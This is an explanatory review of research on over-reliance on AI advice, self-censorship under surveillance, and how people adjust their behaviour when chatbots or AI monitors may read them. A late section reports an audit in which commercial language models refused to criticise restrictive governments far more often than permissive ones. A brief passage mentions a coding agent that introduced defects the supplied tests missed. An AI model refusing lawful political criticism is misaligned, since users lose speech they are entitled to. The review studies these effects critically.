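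In Liu and colleagues' trip-planning task, people in the groups with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. The link between pasting and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance was measured, because a planted error counts as over-reliance if it remains in the final plan, and pasting without editing leaves it there.

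Their finding about the start of a task is more independent of the outcome. Some people began by scrolling through the task page before turning to the chatbot, and this pattern never appeared in groups with high over-reliance. Even so, a 15-minute limit or low motivation could explain both hasty work and retained errors, and Liu and colleagues consider their data insufficient for a predictive model. (An AI company could count the same signs across a vast number of conversations, but usually without knowing which answers were wrong.)

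Clicks on source links are a more direct sign of checking, but they are uncommon. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a study of several chatbots, found that ChatGPT had the highest rates of users hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Users who don't open a link may still have checked the answer elsewhere or already known it.

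Checking sources often helps, but not always. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 11 cases in which people answered correctly after ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer, and in seven of these they had checked its sources. In four other cases, people checked the sources and still agreed with the wrong answer.

A larger experiment found no clear benefit from opening more pages. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with answers from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which was wrong on three chosen at random. Participants could search the web freely while a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Checking was largely habitual, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they checked. When it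 was wrong, the number of pages they opened, whether ordinary websites or other AI tools, did not reliably predict whether they answered correctly.

Checking may still be useful. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so a search could easily seem to confirm it. Their analysis also adjusted for participants' ratings, given after answering, of how difficult each question was for the chatbot. Someone who had just found a mistake would naturally rate the question as difficult, so this adjustment may have hidden part of the benefit of checking.

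Running a test is the coding equivalent of opening a source. Here too, the number of checks matters less than whether any of them could expose the error. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding agent introduced defects that the supplied tests didn't catch, so rerunning those tests wouldn't have helped a programmer find them. A better measure is whether the programmer ran or wrote a test that the faulty code would fail.

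### Changes in confidence

A final answer can also conceal the influence of advice that a person rejects. Researchers can detect some of this influence by asking for confidence twice:

confidence shift = confidence after the advice − confidence before it

Soleimanof and Neufeld of Ivey Business School measured this shift in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports that participants had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the player had given in return. They rated their confidence and then saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below each participant's prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who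 rejected the advice.

It would be a mistake to read this fall as a sign of bias. Take a question with two possible answers, where a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the person is right with probability

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The person should keep their answer but become less confident in it, and the people who rejected the advice did roughly that. The experiment also had no group that rated its confidence twice without advice, so some of the drop in confidence might have happened anyway.

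Advice can raise confidence as well as lower it. On a seven-point scale, Sun and colleagues' participants had an average confidence of 5.22 without AI, 5.93 with right advice and 5.79 with wrong advice, while their accuracy hardly changed. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users were also more confident than people working alone. One likely reason for the difference is that the advice in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment always contradicted the participants, whereas advice in the other experiments often agreed with them.

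Confidence before the advice may be more useful than the shift, because it can help predict who will move towards the advice. Soleimanof and Neufeld also measured how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Among people whose confidence matched poorly, it made less difference.

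## How can anyone measure what people did not say?

Self-censorship usually leaves no record, so researchers have to infer it from things they can count, such as abandoned drafts, falling readership of sensitive articles or refusals to answer a survey question. Most of these methods come from research on social media and online surveillance, and several are older than today's chatbots.

### Deleted drafts

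The most direct evidence is text that someone types and then doesn't send. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, counted such drafts among 3.9 million English-speaking users in the US and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. Working at Facebook, they added software to the boxes where people write posts and comments. If a user typed at least five characters and shared nothing within the next ten minutes, the software recorded one act of self-censorship. It sent Facebook only a record that the user had typed something, not the text. This protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check what they had withheld.

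Over the 17 days, 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment. Users abandoned 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments. The 71% figure depends on how long the researchers watched. Someone who abandons a third of their posts has an 80% chance of abandoning at least one of the next four (1 − (2/3)⁴). Das and Kramer suspect that every user would have abandoned at least one draft eventually. The share of drafts that people abandon is a better figure for comparing groups or periods.

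People delete drafts for many reasons besides fear. Das and Kramer cite a diary study by Sleeper and colleagues in which 18 Facebook users explained why they had decided not to post something. Some wanted to avoid arguing or giving offence. Others thought the post would bore people, didn't fit the image they wanted to present, or was too awkward to post from a phone.

The Facebook data also suggest that fear explains only some of the abandoned posts. Users abandoned 38% of posts to groups, compared with 34% of status updates and 25% of posts on a friend's page. If people mainly worried about who might be reading, they should have felt safer in a group, whose members they can usually identify. Das and Kramer think that people writing to groups often doubted whether the post was relevant.

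The count contains errors in both directions. It includes someone who answers the phone halfway through a post and publishes it 11 minutes later. Das and Kramer defend counting such delays as temporary self-censorship, though they accept that false positives probably inflate their figures. The count omits someone who replaces an angry sentence with a mild one and posts it straight away, and anyone who decides against a post before typing five characters. The true rate of self-censorship could therefore be higher or lower than 33%.

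Das and Kramer only observed what users did, so they make no claims about causes. They found that users whose friends belonged to more separate circles abandoned more posts. Having to suit several audiences may make people cautious, but cautious people may also offend fewer people and so have a wider range of friends. In a randomised version of the study, researchers could show some users a notice about who can read their posts, then compare how many drafts users abandon with and without the notice.

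### Traffic before and after a shock

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's mass surveillance of the internet. The surveillance was already under way, but many people learned about it at the same time, so researchers could compare what people read or searched for before and after.

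Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, did this with 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Reading an encyclopedia article about them is perfectly lawful. The 48 articles together averaged 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. (Penney gives 19.5%, but the reported averages work out at 19.0%.)

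Readership can fall for many reasons, including a general decline in the use of Wikipedia. Researchers can allow for this by subtracting the change in topics that shouldn't worry anyone:

estimated effect = change in sensitive topics − change in neutral topics

Suppose monthly views of sensitive articles fall from 1,000 to 800, while views of neutral articles fall from 1,000 to 950. The estimated effect is

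−20% − (−5%) = −15 percentage points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. The neutral articles are the baseline, on the assumption that both sets would have changed by the same percentage without the shock.

Pre-existing trends can break that assumption. If views of the sensitive articles had already fallen from 1,250 to 1,000 in the previous period, they were losing 20% per period before anything happened. The 15-point gap would then be the continuation of an old trend, and the shock might have had no effect at all. A single measurement before the shock can't reveal this, which is why Penney collected monthly figures from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted a model with separate trends before and after the leaks:

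views = b₀ + b₁ × months since the start + b₂ × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + b₃ × months since the leaks

Here b₁ is the trend before the leaks, b₂ is the immediate jump or drop, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Penney estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. This is much more than 19% because views were rising both before and after the leaks, so they were above their earlier average just before the leaks and below their later average just after.

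How long the effect lasted is less certain. Views soared in November 2012 and July 2014, which Penney attributes to wars in the Middle East, and these two months strongly influence the results. In the model that includes them, the trend after the leaks didn't differ significantly from the trend before. Penney still concludes that the trend changed as well as the level, and Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* quotes Penney's description of the decrease as "possibly even permanent". The data end 14 months after the leaks, too soon to show a permanent change, and even the evidence for a longer-term decline depends on which model is used.

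The choice of neutral topics matters as much as the trends. Penney used two comparison groups, one of security-related articles and one of Wikipedia's most popular articles. Views of articles about US government security forces fell much less than views of the terrorism articles, according to AzVision's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*. This makes a general loss of interest in Wikipedia a less likely explanation for the fall. But news about the NSA may have sent readers to articles on security agencies, which would make the fall in the terrorism articles look larger by comparison. If some readers were instead afraid to look up security agencies, the comparison would understate the effect.

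Researchers also have to show that the sensitive topics are sensitive. Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint, so the average rater leaned slightly towards not avoiding the topics, although Penney reads it as a sign that people would avoid them. The result could still be consistent with the 19% fall in traffic, which requires only a minority of readers to stay away.

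Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches around the time of the Snowden leaks. As Festic, Büchi and colleagues summarise it in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, the study compared privacy-sensitive, embarrassing and neutral search terms in 41 countries. Searches fell for terms that might interest a government and for those that were merely personal. The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports an immediate 5% fall in searches for sensitive terms.

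Google searches can fall because people switch to another search engine. Festic and colleagues also summarise a study by Rosso and colleagues, who found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, rose sharply from June 2013. Some people may have moved their sensitive searches there, and a researcher with only Google's figures would wrongly count them as self-censoring.

Other shocks have had weaker effects. After Germany introduced a law against online hate speech, Maaß and colleagues examined more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages. The share of comments deleted rose slightly for two months, but they found no change in the number or tone of comments. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect and found no direct effect on political expression. (A survey is an awkward way to study people who may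 be afraid to answer surveys.)

Before-and-after studies can show that people's overall behaviour changed at about the time of a shock, and a good comparison group can rule out some other explanations. They show much less about individuals. Wikipedia's figures, for example, count page views rather than people, so views could fall because a few heavy readers stopped completely or because many people read slightly less.

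### Randomised reminders of surveillance

Experimenters can avoid the search for neutral topics by randomly choosing whom to remind of surveillance. *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* (Fisher, 2016) describes an early experiment of this kind, published that year by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University. Stoycheff gave 255 people an online questionnaire and showed different groups different messages about US government surveillance. Participants then saw a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State and said how willing they would be to express an opinion on it.

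People who thought most others disagreed with them were less willing to comment. People who thought they were in the majority but considered surveillance necessary were also less willing, and Stoycheff concluded that surveillance chills even those who believe they have nothing to hide. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Stoycheff could randomise the messages but not people's opinions of surveillance, and people who approve of it may be more cautious or deferential in general. The participants also reported only what they would do about an invented post, on a single occasion.

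Festic and colleagues followed 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users for six weeks in autumn 2023. They told participants that the study was about online news and sent them 19 prompts, each with a short notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a surveillance version, which mentioned the collection of personal data, and otherwise got a control version. One control article covered new abortion bans in US states, and its surveillance version covered women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used in connection with the bans.

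After each article, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online. They could also search for related information and paste a link, or say that they weren't comfortable doing so. For some topics, the researchers asked a personal question, such as whether the participant had been vaccinated against COVID-19, and participants could give discomfort as a reason for not answering.

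Each person saw both kinds of article, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. Comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale after the surveillance articles than after the control articles. The odds of being comfortable searching were 13% lower, and the odds of being comfortable answering the personal question were 23% lower. If 80% of people were comfortable after a control article, about 78% would be comfortable searching and 75% or 76% comfortable answering after a surveillance article.

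These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance, and the randomisation shows that the articles caused them. It is less clear that the articles did so by making people feel watched. On another five-point scale, the surveillance articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points after adjustment, while comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much. The article on period-tracking apps describes a specific danger and shows other people responding to it. Some readers may have learned about a real risk and sensibly decided to keep their information to themselves. Festic and colleagues call this "protective restraint" and want future research to distinguish it from a chilling effect.

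The experiment also shows why a control condition is useful. Participants became more comfortable sharing opinions, by about 0.23 points between the first and last prompts. Without the control articles, researchers comparing early answers with late ones would have concluded that six weeks of reminders about surveillance made people more comfortable sharing opinions.

Although the study lasted six weeks, it measured each effect just after the participant had read the article. Festic and colleagues looked for a cumulative effect by comparing people who happened to receive more reminders with those who received fewer. People with more reminders were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. This was a weak test because participants had a 70% chance of a reminder at each of 19 prompts, so nearly all of them received between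 9 and 17. A group with no reminders would have been a much stronger comparison, but Festic and colleagues say this wasn't feasible.

The long-term effect may be more serious than the immediate one. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) proposes that each data scandal makes people expect worse consequences from communicating online, and that a series of scandals gradually reduces free communication in a society. Experiments with brief reminders cannot test this properly, because their control groups have lived through the same scandals.

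About six months later, Festic and colleagues invited 33 of the participants to focus groups, partly to check whether the experiment resembled real life. Most hadn't noticed a systematic difference between the articles, which suggests that they weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university. The researchers infer that the experiment probably underestimates chilling effects. That is plausible, but the researchers had also shown participants their individual results, and people who have just seen evidence that they censor themselves may more easily remember other times they did so.

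Reminders don't always have an effect. Festic and colleagues summarise an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder with 500 mostly female Austrian students, in which teaching people about online privacy did not significantly change their behaviour. In Festic and colleagues' own experiment, a few people became more comfortable after reading about surveillance, perhaps because they resented the threat to their freedom.

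### Refusing to answer

Surveys can also show silence, because they record when a respondent skips a question, which researchers call item non-response. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, used this measure in an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government violently suppressed mass protests.

Before the main questions, one group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, and another read that encryption kept their answers confidential. A control group read only standard instructions. Everyone then answered three politically sensitive questions and a harmless one about whether it is justified to work more than 50 hours a week. They could choose "prefer not to answer" for any question.

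The table shows the answers to the sensitive questions, with the control group first and the group reminded of surveillance second.

| Is this justified? | Justified | Not justified | Prefer not to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining protests for political change | 32.3% → 29.8% | 39.1% → 37.7% | 28.6% → 32.6% |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 29.7% → 29.3% | 38.6% → 36.5% | 31.7% → 34.2% |
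| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 25.1% → 26.0% | 43.3% → 39.2% | 31.6% → 34.8% |

On average, the reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of their usual level. (One of Karpa's tables prints the effect as 0.003, evidently a misprint for 0.033.) The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 5 points, but the true uncertainty may be greater if the calculation treats three answers from the same person as independent. Most of the evidence comes from the question about protests, since the effect on the sanctions question could easily be due to chance and the effect on the invasion question is only borderline significant.

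If the reminder had merely annoyed people or made them lose interest in the survey, we would expect them to have refused the harmless question more often too, but they didn't. Together with the random assignment, this is fairly convincing evidence that the reminder caused people to withhold political opinions in particular.

Refusals capture only part of what changed. On the invasion question, the share who answered "not justified" fell by 4.2 percentage points, but refusals rose by only 3.2. Support for the invasion rose by the remaining point. That could be chance, or a few people may have given an answer they considered safer. In either case, ignoring refusals would mislead a pollster, because among people who gave an opinion, support for the invasion was 37% in the control group and 40% in the group reminded of surveillance.

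Karpa also found that the reminder mainly affected people who follow foreign media, raising their refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know better which opinions are dangerous. But people who rely on domestic media already refused more often, and Karpa acknowledges that they may have been censoring themselves so much that a reminder could add little. In that case, the small effect would reflect heavy self-censorship, and a researcher who looked only at the change would wrongly conclude that the group censored itself little.

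The size of that existing self-censorship remains unknown. Nearly a third of the control group declined each sensitive question, but some of them may have had no opinion or no interest. The promise of encryption had no detectable effect on refusals, though one might expect it to reduce them if fear were the main reason. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. Participants may also not have believed the promise, which would be understandable because their government had once required people to install software that could decrypt their internet traffic.

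The experiment measured answers within minutes of the reminder, so it can't show whether anyone remained more cautious the next day. It also can't include people who were too wary to take part. Karpa began with 28,201 participants, and most of those who dropped out left in the first few pages, before the reminder. Only 25 left after reading one of the three texts, too few to distort the comparison between groups. But if fear made some of the others leave early, the people with the most to hide are missing from all three groups.

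## Do people hold back when an AI system is listening?

Some people do hold back, but there is little direct evidence of it. Facebook's researchers could count the drafts users abandoned, whereas academics who study chatbots mostly have to ask people what they withhold. Their studies tend to measure hesitation, comfort or opinions about privacy. Few record a question that someone wanted to ask and didn't, and fewer still show that the person was afraid of a particular reader.

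### What holding back looks like

People who share a chatbot account have described holding back in the most detail. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a subscription to a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, mostly with family, friends or coworkers, and interviewed 36 account sharers. Users of a shared account can usually open each other's conversations, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so, which gave users good reason to worry about being read.

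The interviewees held back in several ways:

- Some left out personal details or avoided sensitive subjects altogether.
- Some changed their wording. One wrote more formally and politely because the other users could see every word.
- Some deleted conversations afterwards, used temporary chats that don't appear in the history, or opened a separate free account for private questions.
- Some abandoned the question. One thought about asking for a fortune reading based on their date of birth, then stopped.

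These behaviours differ in how much goes unsaid. A person who moves a question to a temporary chat still asks it but keeps it out of the shared history. A person who leaves out a detail gets an answer to a slightly different question, and a person who gives up gets no answer. A study that counted all of these as self-censorship would exaggerate how much people leave unsaid. A study based on a fall in Google searches would have the same problem if some users had switched to another search engine.

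Song and colleagues don't estimate how common any of this is. They report that 63% of the statements they collected about rules for sharing concerned privacy, but these include rules such as not reading other people's chats, so the figure isn't a rate of self-censorship. They recruited participants through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and call the sample exploratory.

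One interviewee avoided discussing personal worries in the shared account but said they would probably hold back even if they weren't sharing it, which shows why a baseline matters. The interviewees also had human readers in mind: siblings, partners, colleagues and strangers who split the bill. The study is therefore good evidence that people censor themselves when other people can read their chats, but much weaker evidence about how they behave when the only possible readers are the chatbot and the company that runs it.

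### Prudence and suppression

In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 US chatbot users how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots. About 61% were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. Participants also ticked the kinds of information they were most hesitant to share. The table gives some of the results, and its last column gives a rough judgement of what a user would lose by withholding each item.

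| Information | Hesitant to share it | Probable loss from withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 94.8% | Almost none |
| Social security number | 91.4% | Almost none |
| Phone number | 82.8% | Almost none |
| Medical information | 70.0% | Possibly a useful answer about one's health |
| Political affiliation | 28.5% | Little, unless the conversation is about politics |
| Religion | 18.7% | Little, unless the conversation is about religion |

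Withholding a card or passport number is prudent, because a chatbot can answer almost any question without it and a leak could be expensive. Someone who conceals a symptom or drops a lawful question about a protest may go without help they needed. The general question about comfort doesn't distinguish between these cases, because someone who would happily discuss anything except their card number could reasonably answer "uncomfortable".

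Asking whether people would have spoken if nobody could ever read the exchange doesn't fully separate prudence from suppression. Many might also type their phone number under that guarantee, even though withholding it is ordinary prudence. Telling the two apart also depends on whether the user, or anyone else, is worse off because of what went unsaid.

Even the more relevant items in the survey are ambiguous. In a list that includes card numbers and passwords, "medical information" may suggest a patient record more than a question about a sore knee. Someone who keeps their political affiliation to themselves may still ask a chatbot about politics every day. The questionnaire had no item about lawful questions that people wanted to ask and didn't, so none of its percentages is a rate of suppression. (The paper also describes the 35.3% who ticked "favourite family member" in a second list as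 willing to share it. The question was about hesitation, so they were presumably the unwilling ones.)

The sample was not typical of Americans. Gumusel and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and friends. About 61% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 23% of the US population, and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers warn that people's reported attitudes may not match what they do.

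### People also tell chatbots a great deal

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% discussed their finances and 13% sought legal guidance.

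Tran and colleagues see a gap here between concern and behaviour, which researchers often call the privacy paradox. The two findings conflict less than that name suggests, since some people may rate these conversations as sensitive precisely because they have discussed their health in them. The figures also don't measure how much anyone held back. The 53% who didn't report discussing health may have had nothing to ask, and the 47% who did may have left out the most embarrassing part.

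*Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), an older study, looked at what people actually typed. Its 41 participants, mostly students and staff from a computer science setting, answered a simple chatbot's questions on one topic and filled in a form on another. The topics were pets, graduation ceremonies and morning routines. The researchers promised to anonymise the answers and not to share them with any AI company.

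People disclosed more to the chatbot than on the form. The researchers scored each answer from 0, for disclosing nothing, to 2, for volunteering more than the question required. The totals averaged 15.0 for the chatbot and 12.0 for the form, and answers to the chatbot were at least 50% longer. Part of this difference may be conversational style, because "no, not at all" scored higher than a bare "no". Because the comparison was with a form, it can't show whether people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person.

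Afterwards, participants described how they normally protected their privacy when using chatbots. Twelve of the 41 took no measures. Eleven left out identifying details, nine tried to give away as little as possible, and three disguised themselves by changing facts, speaking in generalities or avoiding personal topics such as their beliefs. Most of these measures sound like prudence, and only the last group of three clearly includes people who avoided expressing a view.

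The researchers then compared these habits with the conversations. Of the 12 people who said they minimised information or disguised themselves, only five gave short, guarded answers in the experiment. Four wrote openly and three did a bit of both. One explanation is that people describe their own caution unreliably. Another is that they are usually cautious but relaxed in the experiment because they were promised privacy, as one would expect if fear normally held them back. The study had no group without the promise, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

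*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of five chatbot services, cites research in which people shared intimate information with chatbots at least as readily as with other people, because they felt anonymous and less afraid of judgement. It also cites a 2024 Deloitte survey of US consumers, in which 62% of those who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own medical concerns.

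In the same study, Christakis states as fact that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users "self-censor, avoid high-value use cases, withhold key details". The note attached to this claim gives an argument but no data. Christakis reasons that users who can't tell how a company will treat their conversations will sometimes disclose too much, when the chatbot feels safe, and sometimes too little, when they start to doubt it. This is plausible, but a theory that predicts both more and less disclosure is very hard to disprove unless it specifies who will do which, and when. Until someone tests a prediction that specific, the self-censorship claim is best treated as a hypothesis. Christakis acknowledges elsewhere in the study that there is little evidence about what confidentiality users expect.

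### Who the user thinks is reading

A chatbot user might be wary of being read by people who share the account, the company's staff, an employer, a court, or the chatbot itself. Worrying about the company's staff is realistic, since Christakis found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users in the chat interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Following that warning is prudent, but it may also mean giving up the conversation the user wanted to have.

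Tran and colleagues tested whether the identity of the reader matters. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, such as a hospital, a big technology company, an insurer or a government agency. They also varied the purpose, the country, the subject of the conversations, and the safeguards.

Who received the conversations had no detectable effect on how appropriate or worrying people found the sharing, but asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal details made a difference. Participants were judging what should happen to conversations they had already had, so the result doesn't show that users are indifferent to who reads their chats. Someone could object equally to every recipient on the list but delete a question only when they imagined a police officer reading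 it. The list also left out courts, employers and family members, who are probably the readers many people fear most.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, a 2025 experiment, comes closer to an actual conversation. People talked to a chatbot on two days, once about their feelings and once about facts. The chatbot presented itself either as a companion that remembered past conversations or as a stranger each time. When the conversation about feelings came first, people who had the "stranger" felt more comfortable opening up. When the factual conversation came first, that difference disappeared, and people who had the "companion" enjoyed the experience more.

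Some participants found the companion intrusive, and some felt less judged by the stranger. This suggests that being remembered can itself discourage people from confiding, at least until they get used to the chatbot. But a chatbot that calls itself a stranger may still store the conversation, and the experiment didn't vary who could read it. The results are also about how comfortable people felt, which is only a rough guide to what they left out.

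*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational user interfaces such as chatbots and voice assistants, concludes from earlier research that people often hold back because they see a risk or feel that the system itself is judging them. It also cites a study by Sundar and Kim, who found that people disclosed more personal information if they believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. The same chatbot may therefore make one person more candid and another more guarded, and an average across users could hide both effects.

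### When governments and employers use AI to watch

People may also hold back because someone is using AI to monitor what they say elsewhere. On 16 October 2025, three American unions sued the US government over its monitoring of social media: the United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers. The UAW represents about 120,000 workers in higher education, including many graduate students from abroad.

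In the UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes, and that officials have publicly threatened to punish such views. As a result, they argue, noncitizens have deleted accounts, erased old posts and stayed away from protests, and some union members have given up leadership roles or avoided taking part in union elections.

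A State Department spokesperson responded that the US is not obliged to admit foreigners who engage in anti-American, pro-terrorist or antisemitic hate, or who incite violence. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2026) filed a memorandum supporting the government's motion to dismiss the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public record, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, lists the case as ongoing.

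The unions' main numerical evidence is a survey of their members. According to The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance* (2025), 770 of the UAW members who took part had heard of the surveillance. Of these, 61% said they had changed their behaviour because of it. Among noncitizens the figure was 84%.

The Intercept calls the surveys internal and doesn't explain how the union chose the respondents or how many members didn't reply. The percentages may be too high if members who had changed their behaviour were keener to reply, or too low if the most frightened members avoided the questionnaire. About 470 of the 770 UAW members who responded (61%) reported a change, but the survey can't establish what share of all the union's members changed their behaviour.

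The figures also vary between unions. EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represent the unions, reports that over 60% of the UAW respondents who knew of the programme had changed their social media activity, compared with just over 30% of those from the CWA. The UAW respondents may have included more noncitizens, but given the gap, neither figure can safely be applied to other groups.

The survey also asked people which changes they had made because of the surveillance, so they had to identify the cause themselves. Many of them probably could, since someone who deletes their account the day after an official threatens to revoke visas has little doubt about the reason. AI's part in these changes is much less clear. The government was threatening, detaining and deporting people at the same time, and a student might be just as afraid of an official who read posts by hand. AI may make the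 threat more credible, because software can check far more accounts than officials can, but the survey doesn't isolate that effect.

This case also shows that self-censorship can be prudent and still harm other people. A student who deletes a lawful post to avoid deportation may be making a sensible choice, but others lose the chance to read it.

Song and colleagues' interviews touch briefly on the workplace. One interviewee's employer kept records of activity across its departments, including the history of its shared ChatGPT account, and encouraged staff to ask specific and accurate questions. Another, who used a company account, deleted every conversation so that colleagues wouldn't conclude that she only ever worked or that she didn't know something basic. She used her own free account for personal questions. This is self-censorship in front of colleagues, though it mostly meant moving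 questions to another account. It is weak evidence about software that monitors a whole workforce, because managers seldom supervised these company accounts closely.

### Why refusals don't measure silence

Chatbots' refusals are much easier to measure than people's self-censorship, because researchers can send a chatbot the same requests repeatedly. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published a large audit of this kind, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, in July 2026. PBS reported that the Board wrote seven questions related to political criticism and put them to ten commercial models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

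Meta's Oversight Board compared five countries that restrict speech (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that are more permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). *An Export We Don't Want*, by Board member Suzor, reports that AI models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise the restrictive governments. *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, from EconoTimes, gives average refusal rates of 34% for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones.

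The permissive countries provide a baseline for the models' behaviour, and the 20-point gap is good evidence that these models treat criticism of different governments differently. Suzor infers that the models reflect the restrictive countries' limits on speech and so restrict users everywhere. That may be right, whether or not the companies intended it. But the audit has no baseline for users' behaviour, because the researchers wrote the requests and recorded the replies without any users taking part.

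The audit therefore measures what users would be exposed to if they made similar requests, but it can't show what they would do next. After a refusal, someone might rephrase the request, try another model, write the criticism themselves or give up. Only those who give up stay silent, and they may do so for reasons other than fear.

Refusal counts from real conversations can fall as more people stop asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to criticise a government one month, and it refuses 34% of them, or 340. If 300 of those people stop asking and everyone else tries again, the chatbot will refuse 34% of 700 requests the next month, or 238. The company will see 30% fewer refusals because 300 people have given up, even though its model hasn't changed. An auditor who sent the same test requests in both months would find a refusal rate of 34% each time and wouldn't notice that anyone had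 stopped asking.

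## How do people change themselves to suit an AI judge?

People who know that an AI system will judge them don't always hold back. Some speak, but change how they write or describe themselves. Suppose a job applicant's cover letters become more factual and less personal after employers start screening letters with AI. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The applicant guesses that the software rewards facts. This is conforming to an imagined preference, which is anticipatory conformity in its plainest form.
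- The employer has published a scoring guide that gives points for facts and figures, and the applicant is gaming a known rule. ("Gaming" is a harsh word if the rule is sensible and the applicant simply does what the employer asked.)
- The applicant now drafts letters with an AI writing assistant that tends to suggest facts, and hasn't noticed the difference. This is drifting towards the AI's suggestions.

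The letters look the same in all three cases. Comparing them with the applicant's earlier letters shows that something changed, but not why. To find out why, researchers have to vary the judge, the rule, or whether there is a judge at all, and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Explanation | A human judges by the same stated rule | Someone publishes or changes the rule | Nobody judges |
|---|---|---|---|
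| Imagined preference | Change shrinks | People follow the published rule instead | Change disappears |
| Known rule | Change stays | People follow the new rule | Change disappears |
| Drift | Change stays | Little effect | Change stays while the assistant does, and perhaps longer |

These are predictions from the definitions, and a real applicant may do all three things at once.

### Describing oneself to an AI

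Most of the evidence on imagined preferences comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), which reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Goergen and colleagues expected people to present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI assessor than to a human one.

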